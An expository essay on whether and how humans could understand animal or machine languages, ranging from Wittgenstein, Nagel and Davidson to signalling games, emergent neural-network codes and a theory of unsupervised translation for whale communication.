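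The milder reading draws on the lines just before the remark, where Wittgenstein describes arriving in a country with entirely strange traditions. A visitor there may have mastered the language and still not understand the people. In the same way, we might translate every sentence the lion spoke and still have no idea why he said it. This reading fits the passage better, and it does not imply that anything is untranslatable.

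In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett disagreed with Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion. He thought we would understand it perfectly well, but that language would have made its mind so different from those of ordinary lions that it could tell us little about them. The same worry applies to any animal that learns a code from people.

### Nagel's bat

Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) is about experience rather than speech. Nagel held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be it, and he called this the subjective character of its experience. Most bats find their way by calling and listening to echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in their mouth, but this only suggests what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel concluded that there may be facts about a bat's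 experience that no human language can express.

Nagel thought that people can often know what another person's experience is like, because they are similar enough to take up that person's point of view, so he was not claiming that each individual's experience is private. He also thought that such understanding could be partial. Some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and he suggested that someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine, very roughly, what a bat's sonar is like.

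Nagel also did not claim that people and bats could never communicate, and one of his own examples suggests that they could. A Martian scientist without sight could come to understand lightning as a physical event without ever knowing how it looks to us. The Martian could presumably also discuss lightning with a person. If Nagel is right, we could not fully translate a bat's words for how an echo seems to it, but his argument gives no reason to expect trouble translating its word for a moth.

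Kathleen Akins replied in "What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?" (1993) that we can learn more about a bat's point of view from neuroscience than Nagel allowed. The mustached bat, for example, calls with a long steady note that ends in a quick downward sweep. A moth's beating wings make the steady note's echo flutter. The delay before an echo returns, about six milliseconds for an insect a metre away, gives the distance. As the bat flies towards something, the echo comes back at a higher pitch, so the bat lowers its call to keep the echo within the narrow range it hears best. These findings show which differences the bat can detect, how far its sonar reaches and what the bat mostly uses it for.

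Akins doubted that we can separate how an experience feels from what it represents before we have done the science, so she also doubted that Nagel could know in advance what the science would leave out. The science may still leave something out, but her argument means that an interpreter should find out how a creature's senses work before declaring its experience beyond description.

### Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages

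*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) argues against the larger claim that a whole language might be untranslatable. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for making sense of experience, and conceptual relativists hold that different peoples or periods may have schemes that do not translate into one another. Davidson noticed that relativists describe these schemes in their own language. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", then used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

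That shows only that the usual examples are too mild. The argument against the extreme case goes roughly like this:

1. Two minds have wholly different schemes only if neither can translate the other's language.
2. To say that a stranger has such a language, we need some reason other than a translation to think that the stranger's noises are a language at all.
3. Perhaps a language is whatever organises the world. But nobody can organise a closet without arranging the shoes and shirts in it. If the stranger's words sort things that we can also pick out, we can translate many of them.
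4. Perhaps a language is whatever can fit the evidence. But a theory that fits all the evidence there could ever be is simply true, so the stranger's language would have to be largely true and yet untranslatable.
5. We understand truth in a foreign language only through translation. "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the last three words of that statement translate the German.
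6. We therefore have no way of recognising an untranslatable language as a language.

Davidson questioned whether a chain of translators could get around this problem. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them.

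Nagel attacked the link between truth and translation in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine and so can never understand Gödel's theorem. A philosopher among them could use Davidson's argument to wrongly conclude that there was nothing there to understand. Other beings might be as far beyond us as we are beyond these people. Davidson could reply that they would still understand much of what we say, so translation would fail only in part. This reply is fair, but it makes his conclusion weaker than it first appears, since a language could pass his test and still contain a great deal that we could never grasp.

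Researchers have also recognised communication before they could translate it. In experiments by Zhanna Reznikova and Boris Ryabko, a scout ant found syrup at the end of one branch of a maze with several forks, then returned and touched antennae with its nest-mates. The experimenters removed the scout and replaced the maze so that there was no scent to follow, and the other ants still tended to go to the correct branch. Antenna contacts lasted longer when the route had more forks. Nobody knows what the individual antenna movements mean, so the experimenters inferred communication from the ants' behaviour. This is not a case of total failure of translation, because they knew what the message was about, having put the syrup there themselves.

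Partial failure of translation is a harder case for Davidson. As with "Tolu", an interpreter can often explain the same remark by changing either the meaning or the belief they attribute to the speaker. Davidson argued that we therefore never have to describe a disagreement as a difference in concepts rather than beliefs, and that we could never have grounds to judge that somebody's concepts were radically different from ours.

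Davidson accepted that one language may have a word that matches nothing in another, and that we can make sense of such gaps if we can translate most of what surrounds them. An interpreter could find many such gaps. Suppose we understood everything a stranger said about places and weather but couldn't understand half its words for plants. We would have good reason to think it grouped plants in a way we did not yet understand. Davidson's argument guarantees some common ground with anything we recognise as a speaker, but it doesn't establish how much.

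Davidson's argument also applies only to sentences that somebody can hold true. A hen calling her chicks to food is not putting forward a sentence, so failing to find an English equivalent would give us no reason to deny that her call is a signal. M. Beatrice Fazi argues that a language model, which has no senses, builds a model of "a world" of its own. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson to reply that the language model's words would still be about the world we all share.

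### Signals that describe and direct at once

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to distinguish directive representations from descriptive ones. A list of groceries can be a shopping list, which is directive, or an inventory, which is descriptive. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper bought the wrong things, but if an inventory doesn't match, the list is wrong. Millikan argues that many animal signals are both directive and descriptive at once, and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

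Her account starts from what a signal is for. The proper function of a kind of thing is, roughly, what earlier things of that kind did that explains why there are still more of them. A thing may rarely succeed at its function. The blink reflex survives because it sometimes keeps dirt out of the eye, even if most blinks achieve nothing. A hen's food call exists because it has brought chicks to food, so it is partly an instruction, something like "Come here now and eat!" But coming helps the chicks only if there is food where the hen is, so the call is also partly a description, something like "Here's food now", and it is wrong when there is no food there.

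Millikan thinks that translating a hen's food call as "There is food here, and you should come and eat it" attributes too much reasoning to the chick. A creature that receives a pure description has to combine it with something it wants before it can act. She assumes that a chick doesn't do this, and that the call leads straight to running towards the hen. The signal is therefore simpler than either half of the English translation.

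Unlike the call, the English sentence "There is food here" also belongs to a system in which a person can deny it, remember it until tomorrow, or infer from it that somebody has been shopping. In an earlier paper, "Biosemantics" (1989), Millikan listed storage, inference and negation among the things that separate human beliefs from simple signals. A hen has no call for "There is no food here", and her silence doesn't mean that. Some English sentences come closer to the call. When the person chairing a meeting announces "The meeting is adjourned", the words both describe the situation and get people to leave. But "adjourned" can also be used in other sentences, such as "The meeting is not adjourned."

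On this account, Dennett's question about the leopard call may have no answer. If the call simply sends vervets up trees when there is a leopard, neither "There is a leopard" nor "Run into the trees" is the correct translation, because the call reports the leopard and directs the response without separating the two. If vervets also responded sensibly when the trees were the wrong place to go, they would be using the information about the leopard separately from the instruction, and "There is a leopard" would be a better translation. The same test would show whether Millikan is right about chicks. An interpreter can explain in English how a signal works even when no English sentence works the same way.

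### Alien content and what fixes it

Cappelen and Dever consider AI systems whose outputs might have meanings that human language cannot express. They call such meanings alien content. They imagine a town where people have begun to die younger. A program searches through medical records, weather, traffic and crime reports, and picks out a cause that links some hospital patients, a flock of birds and a recent spell of weather. The cause might be a disease that nobody has named, or it might cut across all our categories, so that we wouldn't know what kind of thing to look for.

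Their more extreme example is a program that makes maps and keeps changing its own methods. It might eventually mix spatial, temporal and political relations in a way nobody could read. Even if a program prints an English sentence such as "Lucie is high risk", those words might express something other than their usual meaning.

Cappelen and Dever doubt that Quine's and Davidson's methods would always produce a translation in such cases. We might find that none of our categories match the ones the system uses. The methods may also have nothing to work on, since they assume that the stranger has beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have neither. (Whether a language model's output means anything is a separate dispute.)

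They suggest two ways to communicate anyway. The first, which they call bridging, is to find a meaning of our own that corresponds to the alien one without being identical to it. For example, a description of a painting can capture part of what the painting shows. Similarly, "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but a listener who treats one as the other will still understand well enough. For stranger meanings, we would have to work out what function the meaning serves in the system and find one of ours that serves a similar function.

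The second is integration, which means adding the alien meaning to our language. Suppose a program's red light comes on for certain things, and we introduce the word "gloobish" for them. If "gloobish" just means "whatever makes the red light come on", we have gained very little, because we could already say that. We want the program's use of the light to give our word its meaning without being part of that meaning, so that "gloobish" picks out the property itself. People do this when they borrow a word from an expert. It is less clear that they can borrow one from a program, which may not know anything and so may not count as an expert.

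Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word mean what it does. On one well-known theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads back to him. Cappelen and Dever think meaning could arise in other ways in a machine. For example, how a web archive collected a model's training text may help determine what the model's words mean. But they don't accept every such explanation. If somebody claims that a pet rock is talking about snow because of where its quartz crystals are, we should ask what meanings are for. Meanings help us assess and explain what a speaker does, and where the crystals are doesn't help us do either for the rock. We can ask the same question about any doubtful theory of what fixes meaning in a machine, and if that fails, we can ask a more general one.

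Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, doubts that we need an endless series of such questions. He thinks that there could be one general theory of what gives any expression its meaning, with special versions for humans and for machines. He also separates three kinds of strangeness that Cappelen and Dever group together:

- A language may have odd categories. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. We might struggle to learn such words, but they are still ordinary predicates, so Eklund does not count them as alien.
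- A language may build its sentences from parts that are neither names nor predicates, nor anything else we are familiar with.
- A language may have nothing that is true or false, even though its users employ it to describe things.

Eklund believes that the last two kinds are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument against them. But he warns that a language can look stranger than it is. In a language made up only of names, "Socrates Plato" might just mean that Socrates is Plato. A machine's English sentences could also look like ours but have a different underlying structure. He considers this very uncertain for present systems, and thinks an alien structure is more likely in a language that a machine developed for itself.

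There is little real evidence of alien content. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe what activates individual units in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 tentatively linked one unit to truth, skin or sun, and only a small fraction of its descriptions accounted for much of a unit's behaviour. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, regard such units as possible signs of alien content but not proof. A unit may respond to several familiar things, or GPT-4 may have described it badly.

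### No word, no concept, or no possible concept

An interpreter who can't find an English expression for something may only be missing a word. For example, if doctors in a town can describe an unnamed disease as a fever that follows contact with certain birds, they could name it, but they would lose nothing by keeping the description. Lacking a sense doesn't always prevent understanding either. Von Frisch couldn't see the polarisation of light as bees do, but he had the concept and could investigate it with a polarising foil.

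In other cases people lack the concept as well, but could acquire it. Physicists had to learn a new concept of simultaneity to understand relativity, because no phrase in the older physics could express it. An interpreter can test whether a stranger's concept is learnable by showing people examples that the stranger has sorted and then asking them to sort new ones. If they agree with the stranger on cases unlike the ones they learned from, they have probably acquired the concept, or one close to it. They could still have learned a different rule that has matched the stranger's so far, just as "green" and "grue" apply to the same things among those examined before a chosen date.

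It is much harder to show that no human could ever acquire a concept. Eklund describes a language that humans couldn't speak, with a separate, unstructured sentence for every set of ways the world might be. Five independent yes-or-no facts allow 32 possible situations, so even a version limited to those facts would require a speaker to learn about 4.3 billion unrelated sentences, one for each set of situations. But English can express the meaning of every one by combining five short sentences with "and", "or" and "not", so humans have the concepts for the language but not the memory to learn it.

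If there are infinitely many independent facts, the limit does apply to what we can express. There are then more sets of situations than there are finite sentences in any fixed vocabulary, so English has no sentence for some of them. This proves that English cannot express some meanings, but not that any animal or machine has those meanings, since their memories are also limited.

For actual minds, the evidence that a concept can't be put into our words will usually be that people have tried to learn it and failed. They might only need better examples or more time. For instance, a category might depend on several hundred measurements at once, so that nobody could apply it by eye. A person with a computer could still apply it correctly, and might eventually work out why the other mind groups things that way.

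## How a shared code can arise through interaction

An interpreter who can only listen has to take a stranger's language as it is. If the two can respond to each other, they may be able to build a code together by trying signals and keeping the ones that work. Mathematicians have studied when this succeeds, and experimenters have watched people and artificial networks attempt it. Success does not by itself show that both sides mean the same thing by their signals.

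### Lewis's signalling game

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis asked how words could get their meanings by convention, when people seem to need words to agree on anything. He described a signalling game in which a sender sees a state of the world, a receiver sees only the sender's signal, and both gain if the receiver's act fits the state.

Suppose a ferry leaves each day from either the north pier or the south pier, equally often. A lookout can see the ferry, and she has a red lamp and a blue lamp. Her partner can see the lamps but not the ferry, and has to walk to one of the piers. The payoffs, with the lookout's first, are:

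| | Partner walks north | Partner walks south |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry at north pier | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ferry at south pier | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The lamps don't appear in the table because they affect the result only through what the partner does. The pair can therefore succeed every day by matching red with north and blue with south, or the reverse. Lewis called each of these a signalling system. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) calls this smallest version of the game the atomic 2-game.

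Some other arrangements are stable but useless. If the lookout always shows red and the partner always walks north, they succeed half the time. The lookout can't improve on this alone because her partner ignores the lamps, and the partner can't because the lamp is always red. Game theorists call this stable arrangement a pooling equilibrium because the sender treats different states alike. The same holds if the partner always walks south, or if the lookout picks a lamp at random.

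Even in a signalling system, the red lamp could mean "The ferry is at the north pier" or "Walk to the north pier". Nothing in the game distinguishes the two readings, so the lamp both describes and directs. Millikan thought the same of a hen's food call.

### Learning a code by trial and error

Two people who could talk would immediately agree on a code for the lamps. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, studied much simpler players, who only tend to repeat whatever has worked before. These players don't need to know they are communicating.

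Their learning rule works like drawing balls from urns. The lookout has one urn for each pier, holding red and blue balls, and she draws from the urn for the pier where the ferry is. Her partner has one urn for each lamp, holding balls marked N and S. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. Each player acts on the ball drawn and puts it back. If the partner reaches the ferry, each player adds another ball of the kind drawn to the urn it came from. Otherwise, the urns stay the same.

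The first four days might go like this:

| Day | Ferry | Lamp | Partner walks | Balls added | Chance of success next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | Red | North | Red to the north urn, N to the red urn | 51% |
| 2 | South | Red | North | None | 51% |
| 3 | South | Blue | South | Blue to the south urn, S to the blue urn | 56% |
| 4 | North | Red | North | Red to the north urn, N to the red urn | 59% |

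After day 1, the lookout's north urn holds two red balls and one blue, and her partner's red urn holds two N balls and one S. If the ferry is at the north pier the next day, their chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 with red plus 1/3 × 1/2 with blue, or 11/18. If it is at the south pier, the chance is 1/2 × 1/3 with red plus 1/2 × 1/2 with blue, or 5/12. The average is 37/72, about 51%.

The first success was luck. If the lookout had drawn a blue ball and her partner had still walked north, the opposite code would have had the head start. A code that is ahead tends to increase its lead. When every urn holds 20 balls of the favoured kind and one of the other, the pair succeeds about 91% of the time.

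Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that, with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, these learners reach one of the signalling systems with probability 1 rather than remaining in a pooling equilibrium.

With more states, the lookout and her partner can get stuck with a flawed code. Suppose there is also an east pier and a green lamp, and the lookout has come to use both red and blue for north, and green for both south and east. Her partner always succeeds when the ferry is at the north pier and half the time otherwise, so he succeeds on two days in three on average. To improve the code, the lookout would have to start using blue for south, for example. But her partner always walks north on blue, so the attempt fails and she doesn't learn to repeat it. Hu and colleagues proved that the players' chance of success rises on average as they learn, but that they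 may settle permanently on a flawed code like this one. They point out that most ordinary languages also have synonyms and ambiguous words.

Their proofs assume that all states are equally likely. If the ferry leaves from the north pier nine days in ten, a partner who always walks north succeeds 90% of the time without any code. Most of the early rewards are for walking north, whichever lamp is lit, so N balls pile up in both of the partner's urns. When the ferry is at the south pier, the partner usually walks the wrong way, and the lookout gets little reward for using a different lamp. In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms discusses how learners in such games can end up pooling, meaning that their signals don't fully distinguish the states. Animals do have alarm calls for rare dangers such as leopards, but a missed alarm does far more harm than a missed ferry, and higher stakes give both sides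 more reason to distinguish the rare state.

### Reaching a goal without a common language

The lookout and her partner adjust to each other, but a stranger might not adjust at all. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, asked whether one side could do all the adjusting. They imagined an extraterrestrial, Alice, contacting a human, Bob, by radio. Bob has a yes-or-no problem that is too hard for him and hopes to get the answer from Alice.

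Alice counts as helpful if some efficient procedure would let somebody get right answers from her, whatever messages came before. This excludes an Alice who scrambles each answer with a secret random bit, since nobody could unscramble her replies.

Bob doesn't know which procedure works with Alice, so he tries them all:

1. He lists every possible program for putting questions to Alice and interpreting her replies.
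2. He runs each program for a limited time and comes back to it later with a longer limit, so that no program can hold him up forever.
3. He uses each program's interpretation of Alice as a witness, and cross-examines the witness about a proposed answer to his problem.
4. If the answer survives repeated cross-examination, he accepts it. Otherwise he moves on.

The cross-examination depends on an earlier theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take an extremely long time. The theorem shows that somebody with modest computing power can check an answer to any such problem by asking a much more powerful witness questions chosen partly at random. A witness defending a false answer will almost certainly fail. Bob therefore loses time when he interprets Alice wrongly, but he is hardly ever misled. Since some program works with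 her, he eventually reaches it.

Bob may take a very long time to find a program that works. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so there are about a million programs 20 bits long and about a trillion 40 bits long. Bob's running time grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program that works. Juba and Sudan proved that he can't avoid this in general, assuming that PSPACE problems are too hard for him to solve alone. For example, Alice might ignore every message that doesn't begin with a certain password, and Bob could find it only by trying possible passwords one after another.

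Bob is also limited to problems whose answers he can check. Juba and Sudan showed that for harder problems, any method he uses will fail with some Alice who would have been helpful to somebody else.

Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended the argument from hard problems to goals of any kind. They call the party with the goal the user and the other party the server, and they define three terms:

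- A goal consists of an environment and a rule that decides, from what happens there, whether the user has succeeded.
- A server is helpful if some strategy for communicating with it would achieve the goal.
- Sensing is a test that tells the user whether things are going well. It is safe if it always detects a lack of progress sooner or later, and viable if some strategy makes it keep reporting success.

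A user whose sensing is safe and viable can achieve the goal with any helpful server by trying strategies in turn and dropping each one when the sensing indicates failure. For example, a computer connected to a printer whose format is unknown could try each format and check what comes out. For goals that the user has to complete only once, Goldreich and colleagues proved that such sensing is necessary as well as sufficient.

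The search takes longer the further down the list the right strategy is, so a user who can guess something about the server should put the most likely strategies first. Critics complained that the method was inefficient. Juba and Sudan (2010) responded in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* with a model in which each side has expectations about the other. If those expectations overlap even slightly, and each side is efficient by its own expectations, the two can succeed quickly.

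The theory suits some goals with animals better than others. An experimenter who wants a robotic bee to send bees to a particular spot can watch whether they arrive. Someone trying to learn what one whale is telling another has no such test, so the theorem doesn't help. Trying everything may also make an animal less willing to cooperate. Alice has to remain helpful whatever Bob has already sent her, but a bird frightened by a bad imitation of its call may not come back. Goldreich and colleagues found that it helps if the user can reset the server after a failed attempt, but an experimenter can't reset an animal.

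Success doesn't prove that Bob has understood Alice either. Juba and Sudan imagined that Alice and Bob gave opposite meanings to "left" and "right", "clockwise" and "counter-clockwise", and so on. Their whole conversation could make sense to both, and neither would find out unless something they did depended on the difference. Juba and Sudan concluded that Bob can verify that he is getting what he wants from Alice, but not that he has learned her language.

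### Messages that cannot be answered

Hans Freudenthal's *Lincos* (1960) describes a language for radio messages to distant planets. A reply could take many years, so the recipient must be able to learn the language from the message alone. According to Juba and Sudan, the message begins by showing numbers as pulses, with five pulses for five. The sender teaches a symbol for "equals" through many examples in which the symbol stands between two equal groups of pulses. Later lessons build on earlier ones, until the language can express physics and simple stories.

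Freudenthal assumed a "humanlike" recipient who would draw the intended conclusions. Juba and Sudan object that nobody has worked out how many examples would be enough. For instance, every example of the form "5 = 5" would also be true if "=" meant "is no greater than" or "divides exactly into". The recipient never sees "3 = 5", but can't tell whether this is because it is false or because the sender hasn't sent it yet.

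In a two-way exchange, the recipient could test its reading by sending "3 = 5" and checking the reply. Quine's linguist does much the same by asking "Gavagai?" when there is no rabbit. The recipient would still have to work out which replies mean yes and no, but it might then discover a misreading. The sender of a one-way message has to prevent every misreading in advance, without knowing anything about the recipient.

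### People inventing a code

People can do better than Bob's exhaustive search, and experiments show roughly how much better. In *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems*, Galantucci (2005) had ten pairs of adults play a video game from separate places. Each player moved a dot around four rooms, each marked with an icon, and could see only the room their own dot was in. The dots started each round in different rooms, and the pair won if the dots ended in the same room after each player moved at most once. Without communicating, a pair could expect to win half the rounds.

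The players could send each other marks drawn on a small pad. The marks faded quickly and drifted steadily down the screen. Only the pen's sideways movements affected their shape, so letters and pictures came out unrecognisable. Nine of the ten pairs reached the target score, in 76 minutes on average, although an experimenter had to keep prompting one player in one of these pairs. In a final test, the other eight successful pairs gained an average of 22.5 points in five minutes with the pad, and lost an average of 16.5 without it.

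Four pairs set up names deliberately. They stopped playing, went round the rooms together and agreed on a sign for each, sometimes bumping a dot against the icon to show what the sign meant. This is very close to Davidson's triangulation. These pairs took 15 to 48 minutes. The others picked up signs gradually by using them and seeing where the partner went, and those that succeeded took 80 to 160 minutes. In the pair that failed, one player used the same sign for the room the dot was in and the room it was about to enter. The partner kept proposing ways to settle the signs' meanings, but the player ignored these proposals.

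Galantucci had given the players a pad, so they knew where to look for signals. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009) removed this help in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*. Each player moved a stick figure around their own box of four coloured squares. Players could see both figures move, but could see only the colours in their own box. They scored a point if they finished on the same colour, and the colours changed every round. Players could signal only by moving their figures, which they also had to do to reach a square.

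Seven of the 12 pairs managed to communicate. Their longest runs of points ranged from 14 to 83, while none of the other five pairs scored more than seven in a row. In most of the successful pairs, both players began by going to the same colour, usually red, whenever they had it. Then a player with no red square would do something odd, such as moving back and forth along one side of the box, to indicate "No red!" The partner noticed and tried another colour. If the two eventually settled on blue in these cases, the movement came to mean "blue". Signs for the remaining colours followed easily.

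The habit of going to red made the odd movement noticeable. In a second version of the game, the colour on which a pair had just scored was never available to both players in the next round, so always choosing red no longer paid off. Only two of 12 pairs succeeded, although any code from the first version would have worked just as well. Across both versions, the partner caught on in all six pairs that had settled on a usual colour before trying to signal, but in only three of the 11 that tried without one.

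These players were fluent speakers who knew that their partner was human and wanted the same result, yet five of the 12 pairs in the easier version never established that anybody was signalling. Lewis's game omits this step because its signals are fixed in advance. Juba and Sudan's model also omits it, since Alice and Bob already know that they are exchanging messages. An interpreter facing an octopus or a whale has to find out which of its movements or sounds are signals, and may first need to learn the animal's ordinary habits to notice when it does something unusual.

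### Codes between neural networks

Computer scientists have set up signalling games between artificial neural networks, using photographs as the states of the world. In a 2017 study by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, a sender network received pictures of two different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet, with one marked as the target. It sent a single symbol to a receiver network, which had to pick the target. Both networks received a reward when the receiver was right, and training adjusted their weights to increase that reward. The symbols had no meaning at the start, and the researchers hoped they would become something like words.

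*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeated the study and examined how the networks represented the pictures. It measured how similar each pair of pictures was in the sender's embeddings and in the receiver's, then checked how well the two sets of similarities agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. After successful training, the networks scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with their input. That input came from a separate vision network already trained to recognise kinds of object, so it placed similar objects close together. The sender's embeddings had largely lost this grouping. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's embeddings, while a cabin and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

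Then Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the pictures with random noise. The networks still chose the right target 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they made the other of the two noise patterns the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The networks seem to have been comparing the two inputs, so a symbol meant something like "the one with more of this property" rather than "beaver".

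Lazaridou and colleagues had tried to prevent this with a harder version, in which the sender and receiver got different photographs of the same kinds of thing. When Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated it, only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded. The best network pair got 83% right on new pictures and 87% right on noise, so the networks could communicate even when there was nothing to recognise. But the evidence against the networks using concepts is weaker here, because to choose correctly between different photographs, they must have used some property that one picture of a beaver tends to share with another.

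Adding more distractor images doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) examines a game in which the receiver has to find the target among 128 images. The message must then carry more information, but the networks could still win by using low-level details, perhaps even individual pixels, to identify each image. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that such studies usually process the images with a fixed vision network, so they show how a code relates to that network's output, but not how communicating might change what the players perceive.

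These small networks learned from one game, whereas a language model learns from human text, so their failure to form human concepts doesn't show that a language model will fail too. But it does show that joint success is poor evidence of shared concepts. The sender and receiver came to sort pictures in nearly the same way, and a person watching them succeed would naturally have assumed it was the human way. Their similar designs and joint training make this close agreement less surprising. A person and an animal that built a code together would have much less reason to expect it.

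An experimenter can test for shared concepts by keeping the game the same but removing whatever the symbols supposedly stand for, as Bouchacourt and Baroni did by substituting noise for images. If the partners still succeed, their earlier success is not evidence that the symbols stood for what was removed.

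## Translating by matching the structure of two systems

An interpreter may have many of a stranger's messages but no way to reply and no record of what was happening when the stranger sent them. The interpreter can still study which words often occur together and which never do, then compare that pattern with the one in English. If the two patterns are similar enough, it may be possible to match the words without any translated examples. Computer scientists call this unsupervised translation, because a program learns it from separate samples of the two languages.

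### Matching points by their distances

Suppose four villages called Ash, Beck, Cole and Dean lie along a straight road, at 0, 1, 3 and 7 kilometres from its start. A traveller has written down the distances between the same four villages in an unknown language:

| | Pim | Rul | Sut | Tov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pim | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Rul | 4 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Sut | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Tov | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

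Only Ash and Dean are 7 kilometres apart, so they must be Rul and Tov in some order. Only Ash and Beck are 1 kilometre apart, so they must be Sut and Tov. Tov is Ash, because Ash is the only town in both pairs. Rul is therefore Dean, Sut is Beck, and Pim is Cole. Of the 24 ways to pair the names, only this one matches every distance.

Now suppose Dean is at 4 kilometres instead of 7. The villages are then at 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the road looks the same from either end. Any matching that fits the traveller's distances will still fit if Ash changes places with Dean and Beck with Cole. Measuring the road more carefully won't help, just as more observation of a speaker would not decide between Quine's rival translation manuals. A fifth village at 9 kilometres would rule out one of the two matchings, because it is 9 kilometres from Ash but only 5 from Dean.

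Near-symmetry is also a problem. If Dean is at 4.1 kilometres, only one matching is exactly right, but a traveller who paces out the distances could easily find that the wrong one fits better.

### How much text a translator would need

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues asked when this approach could work for a language that shares neither grammar nor subject matter with English, using sperm whale communication as their example. To define a correct translation, they imagined a mermaid fluent in both languages. Where English has no words for what a whale says, the mermaid might have to write "(something about echolocation)".

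The interpreter has a sample of whale texts and a set of candidate translators, each of which turns every whale text into an English one. One approach would be to look for the translator whose output most resembles existing English writing, but whales don't talk about smartphones. Goldwasser and colleagues instead use a prior, which gives each English text a probability according to how plausible it is as a translation of something a whale said. A language model that has read about whales might supply one. For whale texts x₁ to xₘ and a prior ρ, the method chooses the translator f that makes this product largest:

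ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ))

For example, suppose the first paragraph of a correct translation says that the speaker has just returned from the reef, and the second says that there were many sea turtles at the reef. An incorrect translation changes "reef" to "ocean basin" in the first paragraph only. Each paragraph is plausible by itself, but the language model GPT-3 assigned the mismatched pair a probability about 10,000 times lower than the correct one. Changing the location in both paragraphs still made the text about 1,000 times less probable than the correct translation, presumably because turtles don't gather in the deep ocean. A translator that makes a mistake has to keep adjusting the rest of the translation to fit it, which should become difficult over enough text.

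Goldwasser and colleagues tested this idea mathematically in two simplified models of language. In the first, every sentence links two things, such as a predator and its prey. They illustrate it with four English sentences and three Welsh ones:

- English: sharks eat salmon; salmon eat herring; sharks eat sharks; herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals).
- Welsh: bwytaodd siarc siarc; bwytaodd eog bennog; bwytaodd siarc eog.

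"Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably matches "eat". "Siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does, so the two should match. "Eog" is the other word that appears with "siarc", so it should be "salmon", which leaves "bennog" for "herring". These matches are roughly correct, and they also show that Welsh puts the verb first.

The general result uses five quantities. English can name n things, and the source language names r of them. The interpreter has m sentences. On average, each thing in the source language has d links to others, which is a rough measure of complexity. The common ground, α, runs from just above 0, where the two languages hardly agree about which things are linked, to 1, where they agree completely. With at least 99% probability, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most a constant times:

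log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

More recordings shrink only the second part. The first part remains because some things may be linked in the same pattern as others. For instance, if three animals each eat the next in a ring, and three others do the same, the interpreter can't use the links within the rings to tell them apart. Such coincidences are rarer when each thing has more links. Common ground matters even more, because halving it means each thing needs four times as many links to keep the first part the same size.

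The second model relies on the fact that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are implausible in any language. It requires no assumptions about grammar. A wrong translator will eventually turn a sensible whale text into nonsense. Suppose one English text in ten is nonsense and a translator gets 5% of whale texts wrong. Each whale text then has a 0.5% chance of producing nonsense. After 1,000 texts, the chance that the translator has produced none is about 0.7%. Out of a million such translators, about 6,700 would still look acceptable. After 5,000 texts, it is very unlikely that any would.

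In this model, the error is at most a constant times:

log(number of candidate translators) / (α × the smaller of m and the number of distinct texts)

Here α is the proportion of nonsense. The number of distinct texts matters because a repeated message provides no new test. If a species has only 200 different messages, an interpreter who has recorded all of them gains nothing from another year of recording at sea. Both models therefore imply that a complex language is easier to translate than a simple one, given the same common ground. Goldwasser and colleagues confirmed the predicted trends with small artificial languages, such as one with nine items to match against ten.

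A collection of whale recordings could break several of the theory's assumptions:

- The theory starts from written text, so somebody must already have divided the sounds into the right units. For sperm whales this means deciding which differences matter in their patterns of clicks, called codas.
- The correct translator must be among the candidates, and in the main version it must give every different source text a different translation.
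- The prior must allow every correct translation at least some probability. A language model's idea of what a whale would plausibly say comes from people.
- The first model assumes that messages are built from reusable parts. If whale messages resemble Millikan's hen calls, there may also be no English sentence that works in the same way.

The results also concern only how much data is enough in principle. Finding the best translator among all the candidates could take far too much computation.

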